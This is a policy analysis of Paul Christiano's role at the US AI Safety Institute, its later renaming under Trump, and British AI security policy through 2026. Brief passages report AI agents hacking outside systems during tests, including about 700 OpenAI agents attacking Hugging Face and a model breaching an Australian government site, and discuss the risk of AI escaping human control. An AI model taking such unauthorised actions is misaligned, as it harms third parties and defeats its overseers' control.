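Biden's executive order gave the Commerce Department new duties on advanced AI, and the department set up the US AI Safety Institute to carry them out. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The following April she named Paul Christiano, a member of the British taskforce's first advisory board, as the institute's head of AI safety. By then VentureBeat, a technology news site, had reported that scientists at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over him.

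### A new job for a measurement agency

The institute was part of NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) reported that NIST would also lead work on many of the guidance documents the order called for.

The institute's original remit went well beyond catastrophes. The US Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known harms. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, also lists algorithmic discrimination and privacy. Critics such as Deborah Raji feared that a focus on extinction would push aside such present-day problems.

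NIST had some relevant experience, having published cybersecurity standards for years and an AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. But measurement scientists usually look for more reliable ways to measure quantities that people already know how to define. There was no settled definition of when a language model was "capable" of helping someone build a weapon, and few people had tried to test for it.

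The department therefore planned from the start to use outside expertise. "We can't do it alone," Raimondo told the summit, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, and she promised to call on academics and companies to join a consortium. NIST (2023) invited applications the next day, asking for help developing new ways to evaluate AI systems. After a year the consortium had about 280 members, according to the US Department of Commerce. A consortium that size could suggest methods, but the institute still needed its own staff to test confidential models and take responsibility for the results.

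In March 2024 Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the US AI Safety Institute. Its successor still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. With this budget, the institute could not outbid AI companies for researchers, so, like Ian Hogarth's taskforce in London, it was most likely to attract people who already thought the work was urgent.

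### Christiano's career

Christiano has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he ran the language model alignment team. His best-known work there was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose which of a model's answers they prefer. Developers train a second model on those choices to predict what people will like, then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

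The Commerce Department called RLHF, Christiano's best-known contribution to safety, "a foundational technical AI safety technique". RLHF also served the industry's commercial interests by helping to turn language models into products that people wanted to use.

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC does theoretical research on alignment. He also started its evaluations project, ARC Evals, which gave him experience directly relevant to the government job. ARC Evals worked with the British taskforce and later became part of a separate non-profit, METR.

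### His ties to the network

Nothing suggests that the network paid Christiano while he worked for the government. His NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), appears to mark him as a federal employee, so the ban on outside pay for government work would have applied to him. He therefore lacked the strongest kind of tie to the network, unlike a Horizon fellow in a Senate office.

The Citizens had reported that Christiano was once a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. That role links him to the funder much more closely than his years at OpenAI, one of its many grantees, because an adviser helps a funder decide what is worth supporting.

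Open Philanthropy first funded ARC, the organisation Christiano founded, in March 2022, with $265,000 for general support. That November it recommended another $1.25 million over two years. If ARC spent the second grant on schedule, it was still using the money when Christiano joined the government in April 2024.

It is uncertain whether Christiano still had a formal role at ARC by then. Grantable's summary of ARC's 2024 tax filing lists him as an unpaid board member who worked 15 minutes a week, with Jacob Hilton as president. These filings include people who served for only part of the year, so the entry does not show that he stayed on the board after his government appointment. If he did, federal conflict-of-interest law would have barred him from taking part in any decision to fund ARC.

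VentureBeat described Christiano as known for his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, and The Daily Beast called him a key figure in effective altruist circles. Neither quoted him calling himself an effective altruist. His belief that AI could be catastrophic is much better documented, because he has stated it publicly and given numerical estimates of the risk.

### The reported staff revolt

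VentureBeat reported in March 2024, about a month before the appointment became official, that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign because they feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity". It added that the decision was said to have come directly from Raimondo. One source alleged that the agency had rushed him through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day.

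The report relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", who asked to remain anonymous. VentureBeat did not say whether the sources worked at NIST. Some effective altruists who discussed the article online thought VentureBeat would have mentioned it if they did, while others pointed out that naming their employer could have exposed them.

VentureBeat did not say how many people had threatened to resign, and its article would be accurate whether there were three or fifty. It named no one who objected and cited no letter or internal message. It had contacted Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, but none had replied by publication.

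The timing is also a reason for caution. If staff really learned of the appointment on the day of the article, their threats were at most a few hours old, and people do not always act on what they say when they first hear unwelcome news. Ars Technica returned to the story in April. The long passage quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* still describes the staff's opposition as "rumors" and mentions no resignations. Some scientists may have left quietly, but no one has publicly confirmed that anybody resigned over Christiano.

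Some NIST employees probably did object. NIST prides itself on careful measurement, so its staff had reason to worry about a fast appointment to lead a programme unlike the agency's usual work. NIST was also already under pressure from the House Science Committee over its planned grant to RAND. The report is much weaker evidence of a revolt, which would require many people or some collective action.

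Other outlets changed the story as they repeated it. A week later, a Daily Beast opinion piece wrote of "a mutiny brewing" without mentioning that the sources were anonymous, and stated as fact that Raimondo was responsible for fast-tracking Christiano. Ars Technica was more careful about the sourcing, but where VentureBeat had reported a worry about his association with a movement, it wrote that staff were upset "seemingly because of" his "AI doomer" views.

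#### Divyansh Kaushik's two points

The only named expert in VentureBeat's article was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation. He said the executive order gave NIST and the institute specific tasks, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He also defended the speed of the hiring in a post on X, saying the order's deadlines required it.

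"Extremely qualified" is an accurate description of Christiano for testing AI models, but a doubtful one for assessing the weapons themselves. He trained in mathematics and computer science, and could find out what a model was able to do when pushed hard, but judging whether its advice on growing a pathogen would work takes a biologist. The institute needed both kinds of expertise.

Kaushik also argued that NIST's methods needed protection whoever got the job. He called the agency's traditional research methodical and "highly grounded", and said that testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was "uncharted territory". He understood why its scientists were apprehensive. If the appointment caused the best of them to leave, he hoped Raimondo would weigh what she stood to lose and reconsider.

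### The rest of the leadership

Raimondo appointed Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer in February 2024. Kelly came from the White House, where she had been "a key contributor" to the executive order, according to a colleague quoted by the US Department of Commerce. In April, Raimondo added Christiano and four others. The table is based on the department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

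| Appointee | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | OpenAI; founder of ARC |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Director of an AI division at the University of Southern California; former programme manager at the research agencies DARPA and IARPA |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Deputy chief operating officer of the Commerce Department's economic development agency |
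| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Professor of political science at Stanford, on public service leave |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office; earlier a senior policy adviser at NIST |

The department's biographies of the other four mention neither Open Philanthropy nor effective altruism. The biographies would not necessarily list old research grants, and universities the size of Stanford take money from many foundations. Russell had also worked at IARPA, which Jason Matheny once directed, but sharing a former government employer with Matheny would be a very weak connection to Open Philanthropy.

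This evidence suggests that the institute drew its leaders more from Biden's White House than from the network. Kelly and Latonero had both worked on the executive order that the institute was to carry out. Reich's job was to bring in the views of civil society groups, which partly addressed the complaint that a narrow circle was setting the agenda.

However, Christiano had more influence than the headcount suggests. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that mattered for national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. Any effect the network's ideas had on the institute's findings would most likely have come through his work. Campbell managed staff and operations, and Latonero dealt with foreign governments.

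Press coverage also focused on Christiano, though for a different reason. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) used "AI 'doomer'" in its headline. FedScoop described the group more plainly as administration officials, academics and a former OpenAI manager.

### His view of the risk and his link to a funder

Critics often objected both that Christiano's estimate of the danger from AI was so high that he could not judge models fairly and that he had links to a philanthropy with an agenda. Either objection could be true without the other, and each would affect the institute's work differently.

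Headlines exaggerated Christiano's estimate of the risk from AI. On the Bankless podcast in 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover in which people die at "something like" 10–20%. He said that the overall chance of doom might approach 50-50 shortly after AI systems reached human level. The Daily Beast reported this as a coin flip on AI eradicating humanity. SiliconANGLE gave only the 50% figure, without the condition about human-level systems. Even the lower figure is alarming, and many AI researchers would reject it.

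In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these numbers as his "subjective beliefs", not the output of a precise model. They cannot show whether he has become more or less pessimistic since 2023, because his earlier figures had no fixed time limit.

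Beliefs like these can affect a test even when the tester is honest. Suppose each attempt at a dangerous question independently has a 5% chance of getting a usable answer from a model. A tester who makes three attempts has about a 14% chance of seeing at least one success, while one who makes a hundred has a chance of more than 99%. A tester who expects to find danger has more reason to keep trying than one who thinks the danger is science fiction.

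A tester's beliefs also affect which abilities they examine first and how much help from a model they count as dangerous. Those beliefs should have much less effect on the scoring once the institute has fixed the questions, the number of attempts and the pass mark. NIST's traditional methods could therefore limit the problem, as Kaushik hoped. If a laboratory writes down its procedure in advance and publishes enough for others to repeat the test, a sceptic can check the result. Some tests will involve details too dangerous to publish, but a second government team could repeat those.

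Removing everyone with strong views would not help much, because a confident sceptic would have the opposite bias. In a similar argument on Slashdot, one reader wrote that nobody hires a security guard to assume that everything is fine, and another wanted someone who could see both the good and the bad in AI. The first was right about searching for dangerous abilities, and the second about interpreting the results.

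The link to Open Philanthropy is less relevant to test results. Open Philanthropy does not sell AI models, and Christiano is not known to have had anything to gain from it by scoring a model harshly or leniently. Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in Anthropic, one of the first companies to let the institute test its models before release. Any influence from that investment would have favoured lenient results for Anthropic, whereas Christiano's critics feared that he would be too alarmed.

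Funding ties are a bigger concern when a government body awards money or contracts. Open Philanthropy had supported ARC, RAND and several other organisations that could reasonably have bid to work for the institute. An official who had advised the funder and founded one of its grantees should have stayed out of choosing among them. The Commerce Department's announcement mentioned ARC and METR but not Open Philanthropy, and it did not say which decisions Christiano would stay out of. A short list of those decisions would have answered the most reasonable part of the complaint.

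His history with OpenAI bears more directly on the tests. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) says that Kelly's institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Christiano would therefore have been responsible for testing his former employer's models. The British government had not said whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. If he did, he would have had a reason to be lenient with the company.

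### From government tester to OpenAI's board

Public accounts of what Christiano did in office are brief. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, says he worked on evaluating frontier models, including their abilities with national security implications, and on ways to reduce the associated risks. This closely matches the duties in the Commerce Department's original announcement. The Foundation does not say which tests he designed, what the results were or whether a company changed a model in response, so its account gives little basis for judging whether his beliefs affected the results.

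Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Christiano stayed when the new administration replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and at some point his title became senior technical adviser. The administration's attitude to AI safety was very different from its predecessor's, and keeping him suggests that officials found his technical skills useful, though they did not necessarily agree with his view of the risk.

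On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board and the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government job in the past tense and said he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit. But the foundation wrote in its notice that he "is" an adviser at CAISI and will be only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, also called him a current adviser to the government. So he had not left the government when he joined the board.

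This conflict of interest is more serious than anything his critics had documented in 2024, because a serving adviser to the federal body that tests AI models now helps govern a company that makes them. The foundation says he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The recusal from all evaluations makes sense, since a harsh result for one of OpenAI's rivals could benefit OpenAI. But it also means he can no longer do the work Raimondo hired him to do, and the foundation does not say in its notice what he will still advise the government on.

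## What happened when governments changed

Paul Christiano, hired by Joe Biden's officials, kept his government post when Donald Trump took office, but many others in this history did not keep theirs. Ben Buchanan left the White House when Biden did, and Rishi Sunak had lost office the previous summer.

These changes of government offer a rough test of the critics' claim. If AI safety ideas had entered government only because the network's people and their political patrons put them there, the ideas should have faded once those people left, unless officials had their own reasons to keep them. The American case is the harder test, because Trump came to office opposed to his predecessor's approach to AI, while Britain's changes of prime minister brought no comparable break.

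### The American retreat of 2025

Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 soon after he returned to office in January 2025. The repeal ended companies' duty to tell the government about large training runs and the results of safety tests. It did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*).

The institute still seemed likely to collapse. On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees of NIST, the institute's parent agency. The planned cuts would affect employees on probation, which usually lasts a year, and most of the institute's staff had been hired within the past year. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST had no permanent director either.

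Groups that campaign on AI risk protested the cuts. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called them "a gift to China". His objection was predictable. The views of Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, are more informative because no one has reported a tie between him and the network. Lutnick had told senators at his confirmation hearing that NIST employed some of the world's greatest scientists and that he wanted "light-touch" AI standards like those the United States already had for cybersecurity.

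The institute survived, and in June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet he kept the national security part of the institute's remit, and CAISI would go on evaluating commercial AI systems and checking that they were secure. His statement did not mention discrimination, privacy or the authentication of AI-generated content, which had been among the institute's original concerns.

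So far, the test mostly favours the critics. After Biden's officials left, the new administration soon revoked the order and dropped the word "safety". A small testing team remained, but governments often leave small teams alone because closing them takes effort.

### Security officials take over

CAISI's best-known publications under Trump were about Chinese models. It reported weaknesses in DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd praised this work for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Such tests can find real dangers, but they also help American companies compete, so a government could value them without sharing any of the network's fears.

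The administration's interest in the dangers of American models grew in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos. The company let only about 40 organisations use a preview of the model because it was so good at hacking. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Even so, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was due to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April.

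Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gives the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, much of the credit. He worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Wiles, who had seldom dealt with AI policy, was receptive. Bessent is the clearest example of an official with his own reason to act. Anthropic, which has ties to the network, supplied some of what the US government knew about Mythos, but the NSA could try the model for itself.

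On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

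Trump's order has a lot in common with Biden's, which he repealed. Both applied to models above a set threshold and gave officials a way to learn about danger early. Biden required companies to send reports, whereas Trump asked them to share the models themselves but made this voluntary. Trump's order was also narrower, since its benchmarks covered hacking, while Biden's order covered security threats more widely.

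That same month the Republican administration went further than Biden's order, which had required companies to report on their models. Citing national security, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign users from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most capable models. Lutnick lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later and said the company had dealt with the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

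### CAISI loses its role and its directors

This new interest did not extend to CAISI. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Budd asked the administration to let it continue, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted a law making it a permanent part of NIST. In July the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. By September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was calling on the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, which Congress would need to write any of those reviews into law.

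The centre also kept losing its directors. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as director. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

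Burns's removal does not appear to have been a purge of the network. His only reported tie to it was having worked at two AI companies, and the reported objection was to the one in a dispute with the Pentagon. In choosing him, officials in an administration hostile to AI "doomers" had turned to the same few companies for an expert as Biden's officials and the British had, presumably because few people elsewhere knew how to test these models.

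Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not explain why. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

Raman was still doing both jobs in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In September, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *Beth Puchek Named CPSC Chief AI Officer*. The centre had also lost staff and stopped publishing research.

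Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials there could suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened.

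### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the administration began to attack effective altruism by name. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Nolan and Forlini also quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who called its ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini describe the campaign as an effort to discredit worry about AI before it could lead to legislation.

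A memo criticising effective altruism was circulating in the White House by the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House had written it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and listed Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among those who built the movement's network. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser also brought up Daniela's marriage to a former head of a philanthropy that funds AI safety.

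The Amodeis reject the label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Dario has said in interviews that he is not a member. These denials concern how the two describe themselves and do not affect the documented ties, including the marriage and Dustin Moskovitz's investment in the company. The memo's version of history is much harder to defend, since two Oxford philosophers founded the movement more than a decade before Anthropic existed.

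The memo also attacked the effective altruism movement over veganism, abortion and the possible rights of digital minds, without connecting Amodei directly to any of them. None of this is relevant to whether an AI agent can escape its developer's control. The campaign matters for the test because it makes it much less likely that the administration later adopted a safety measure to please a movement its officials publicly despised.

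### The September accord

On 29 September, five days after Curi and Caputo's article, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety pact. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing", according to the Associated Press (AP). Another AP report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), says the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies complied.

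Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks. The force includes Emil Michael, who had called effective altruism dangerous a few weeks earlier. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser and a longstanding critic of the movement, sits on the advisory council.

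Days before the accord, the United States had announced a new AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This was notable because the administration usually defended fast development as the way to beat China. But the announcement did not commit either country to a limit on AI, and rival governments often keep such channels open for dangers they have no plans to reduce.

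#### What prompted these steps

The summer's incidents are the most obvious cause. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In the worst case, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, the testing group that grew out of Christiano's ARC Evals, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part. METR comes from the network, but the basic facts do not depend on its report, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and OpenAI had admitted that its agents were probably responsible.

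Company heads added to the pressure. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development after the incidents, according to Curi and Caputo. Anthropic has close ties to the network, while OpenAI's main documented tie is an old grant. Executives might also welcome a slowdown that held back their rivals, which was the critics' complaint about licensing in 2023. But their warnings carry some weight because they were admitting that their own products had misbehaved, shortly before Anthropic was expected to go public.

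Trump rejected an international slowdown, and his reasons for agreeing to the accord may have been mainly political. Midterm elections were weeks away, the public was increasingly worried about AI, and a voluntary pact let him respond without asking Congress for a law. The accord is therefore good evidence that he thought voters' worries needed an answer, but weak evidence that his officials had examined the risk of losing control of AI and found it serious. Executive Order 14409 is better evidence of a considered judgement, since it gave national security agencies lasting work and Trump signed it before most of the summer's incidents came to light.

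### Britain under three prime ministers

UK AISI went through two changes of prime minister. Keir Starmer's Labour government inherited it from Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024 and renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Meyer, the government said the institute would stop working on societal problems such as bias and disinformation. The announcement came days after Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration on responsible AI at a summit in Paris, and it may have been partly an attempt to stay close to Washington.

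The institute's funding did not shrink when its remit did. An opinion piece in Mint reports that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025 and that its annual budget is about £66 million. That funding makes it the best-funded body of its kind in the world. Inertia is a poor explanation for such a large sum, because a new government could easily have cut the funding of a young institute that its opponents had created.

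Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026. He dissolved the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and merged most of it into the business ministry. But he also promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

The institute's best-known work depends on voluntary access to American products, which British funding cannot guarantee, and that access soon came under threat. In September there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Narayan announced in October that the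 institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express noted that he did not list them all.

On 24 October the government promised the institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. In September, news had emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training. Both incidents were good reasons to pay for more testing, even for a minister who did not accept any long-term theory about AI.

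#### The letter of 29 November

Burnham's interest in AI came late. When he took office, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Then in late November a cyberattack forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and the institute's leaders wrote to him.

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned him about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believed AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained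 "highly uncertain". They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for the compact: humans should be able to control AI, developers should be open about its risks, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be confident that AI does good.

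AI safety researchers have pressed the first of those aims hardest. The Taskforce had planned to demonstrate loss of control to delegates at the 2023 summit, and three years later loss of control had become the central point of a Labour prime minister's foreign policy on AI. Neither signatory of the letter has a reported tie to the network. Henry de Zoete came from Conservative politics and business, and Nate Burnikell came from the civil service.

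Both men had helped to set up the institute and presumably relied on evidence from its researchers, some of whom were recruited from the AI safety field, so their signatures do not make the letter an outside opinion. Burnham's change of mind is not a separate check on the institute's reasoning either, because he quoted its conclusion as the basis for his own. He had talked to Amodei and Hassabis the day before the date on the letter, but both run companies whose models the institute tests, and one has close ties to the network. The cyberattack was a more independent reason for concern. His office thought AI tools had probably enabled it, though investigators had not finished their work. The attack is a much stronger reason to spend money on cyber defence than to expect AI to escape human control.

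### Which parts of the agenda survived

The table compares what the two governments had taken up in 2023 with the position in late 2026.

| Part of the 2023 agenda | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for hacking ability | Continues, with security agencies in charge and classified results | Continues, with more money |
| Access before release | Voluntary; the government encourages 30 days | Voluntary; also affected by American policy |
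| Company reports on training and safety tests | Trump repealed the duty | Voluntary |
| Work on bias and other social harms | Absent from Lutnick's account of CAISI's purpose | Dropped in February 2025 |
| Public test findings | CAISSI has stopped publishing | The institute still publishes |
| Keeping AI under human control | A voluntary accord, with no stated plan to monitor it | One of Burnham's four aims for the G20 |

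Security testing lasted best, and it is the area where the network's priorities overlap most with those of intelligence officials. The NSA would want to know whether a model can break into a bank's computers even if Open Philanthropy had never made a grant. The survival of security testing therefore shows that officials had their own reasons to support that part of the agenda, but it is little evidence that they shared the fears that set the network apart.

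Work on social harms fared worst in both countries, as Deborah Raji and other critics had feared. But Trump's and Starmer's governments dropped this work after the politicians who had brought in the network's people had left office. Trump's officials were hostile to regulation in general, and no one has shown that they needed the network's encouragement to do so.

Loss of control is the most useful part of the agenda for the test, because fewer officials would have taken it up unprompted. It was barely visible in US policy from the repeal of Biden's order until AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers. Official interest fell when the people who had promoted it left, which fits the critics' account of 2023 fairly well. But by September 2026, officials who openly disliked the network were responding to the same danger, with better evidence than anyone had had at Bletchley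 Park, which is evidence against the idea that a government would care only because of such people.

The test has other weaknesses. Some of the network's people never left, including Christiano and several of the British institute's researchers, while some of its strongest opponents did. Sacks gave up his White House job early in 2026, and Sriram Krishnan, his ally on AI policy, was due to leave by the end of June, although Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on their work. The administration's change of course may be partly due to which staff remained, which is the same kind of explanation that critics gave for Biden's policy.

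Names are also a poor guide to what these bodies do. The British institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 and now warns the prime minister that humans could lose control of AI. The American centre has had three names in three years. Because its work is unpublished, no one outside government can tell whether it still looks for that danger or only for weaknesses that a foreign rival could exploit.

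## How the placements compare with each other and with those of other funders

The British taskforce, the Horizon fellowships, the think tanks and the US AI Safety Institute differed widely in who paid the people involved and who could overrule them.

| | UK taskforce | Horizon fellows | CSET and RAND | Paul Christiano at the US institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The government for its own staff; unclear for secondees | Horizon, at first with money from Open Philanthropy and its main donors | The government for officials; the think tank for outside advisers | The government |
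| Who selected | Ian Hogarth, ministers and officials | Horizon chose the fellows; offices chose among them | White House officials, including Jason Matheny, for staff; the think tanks for advisers | Reportedly Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary |
| Strongest tie | For some secondees, a current job at a funded organisation | A current salary | A past job for officials; a current salary for advisers | A past advisory role at the funder |
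| Power of the post | Designing and running tests; advising ministers | Research, advice and drafting | Coordinating policy for officials; suggesting text for advisers | Designing and running tests |
| What was public | Leading names and partners, but not their grants | Names and hosts; Senate forms need not name Horizon's donors | The funder's grants, but not RAND's drafts | Past jobs, but not the link to Open Philanthropy |
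| Who could overrule | Senior civil servants and ministers | Senior aides and the member of Congress, or agency managers | Senior White House staff and the president | The institute's director and the commerce secretary |

The staff with the closest financial ties to the network held some of the least powerful posts. Horizon fellows were paid from outside government but could do little more than research, advise and draft. Christiano and the British testers had a large say in how their governments examined AI models, and no one has reported that the network paid Christiano while he did this work.

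A fellow in a senator's office raises different worries from a civil servant who directs tests, such as Christiano. Senior aides, the senator, a committee and the rest of Congress can all stop a fellow's draft, and they can object to a bill without understanding neural networks. They may not know that a donor with strong views paid for the advice, but a form that named the donor would largely fix that. Christiano's superiors could overrule him too, but they will rarely have grounds to if they can't tell whether a model was tested hard enough. Repeating the tests would help with that more than a list of his past grants.

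The four groups also overlap. Matheny led CSET, hired from it for the White House and then ran RAND. He sat on Horizon's advisory board at one point, according to the Washington Examiner. Christiano advised the British taskforce before he joined the American institute. Some of the same people were therefore involved in several of the four bodies' decisions to turn to the network's people.

### Older fellowships and Eric Schmidt's network

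Outside groups have paid for experts in Congress for half a century. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began its fellowships in 1973 and has since given more than 3,400 scientists and engineers experience of policy work, according to *From Bench to Bureaucracy*, an article on science policy careers. In October 2003 the House passed a resolution that recognised the programme's 30th anniversary and pledged continued support, according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Resolution Recognizes Congressional Fellowship Programs* (2003).

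Some sponsors in the AAAS scheme focus on a single field. Three American societies for agronomy, crop science and soil science have sent members to Congress as fellows for more than 30 years, according to Science Societies' *New Congressional Science Fellow begins work in DC*. Tim Stretton's rule that fellows should avoid their funder's policy interests would probably bar a soil scientist sponsored by these societies from working on budgets for farm research.

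These fellows also find offices in a similar way to Horizon's. The American Geophysical Union, another sponsor, says that its fellows interview with offices and then decide where to work, and that the topics, the politician's values and the office's culture all affect the match (AGU, 2023). The kind of self-selection that makes Horizon's influence hard to measure is therefore normal.

The nearest precedent for a philanthropy with a strong interest in one subject placing people in government is the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's programme, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. Travis Moore, a former House staffer, modelled TechCongress on it. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* reports that TechCongress has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices and that, according to Moore, about two-thirds of its graduates go on to public service or non-profits.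 TechCongress fellows work on a wide range of issues. One helped with a broadband bill and an antitrust report while placed in the House Speaker's office. Another, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, worked on renewing a programme that funds research by small businesses.

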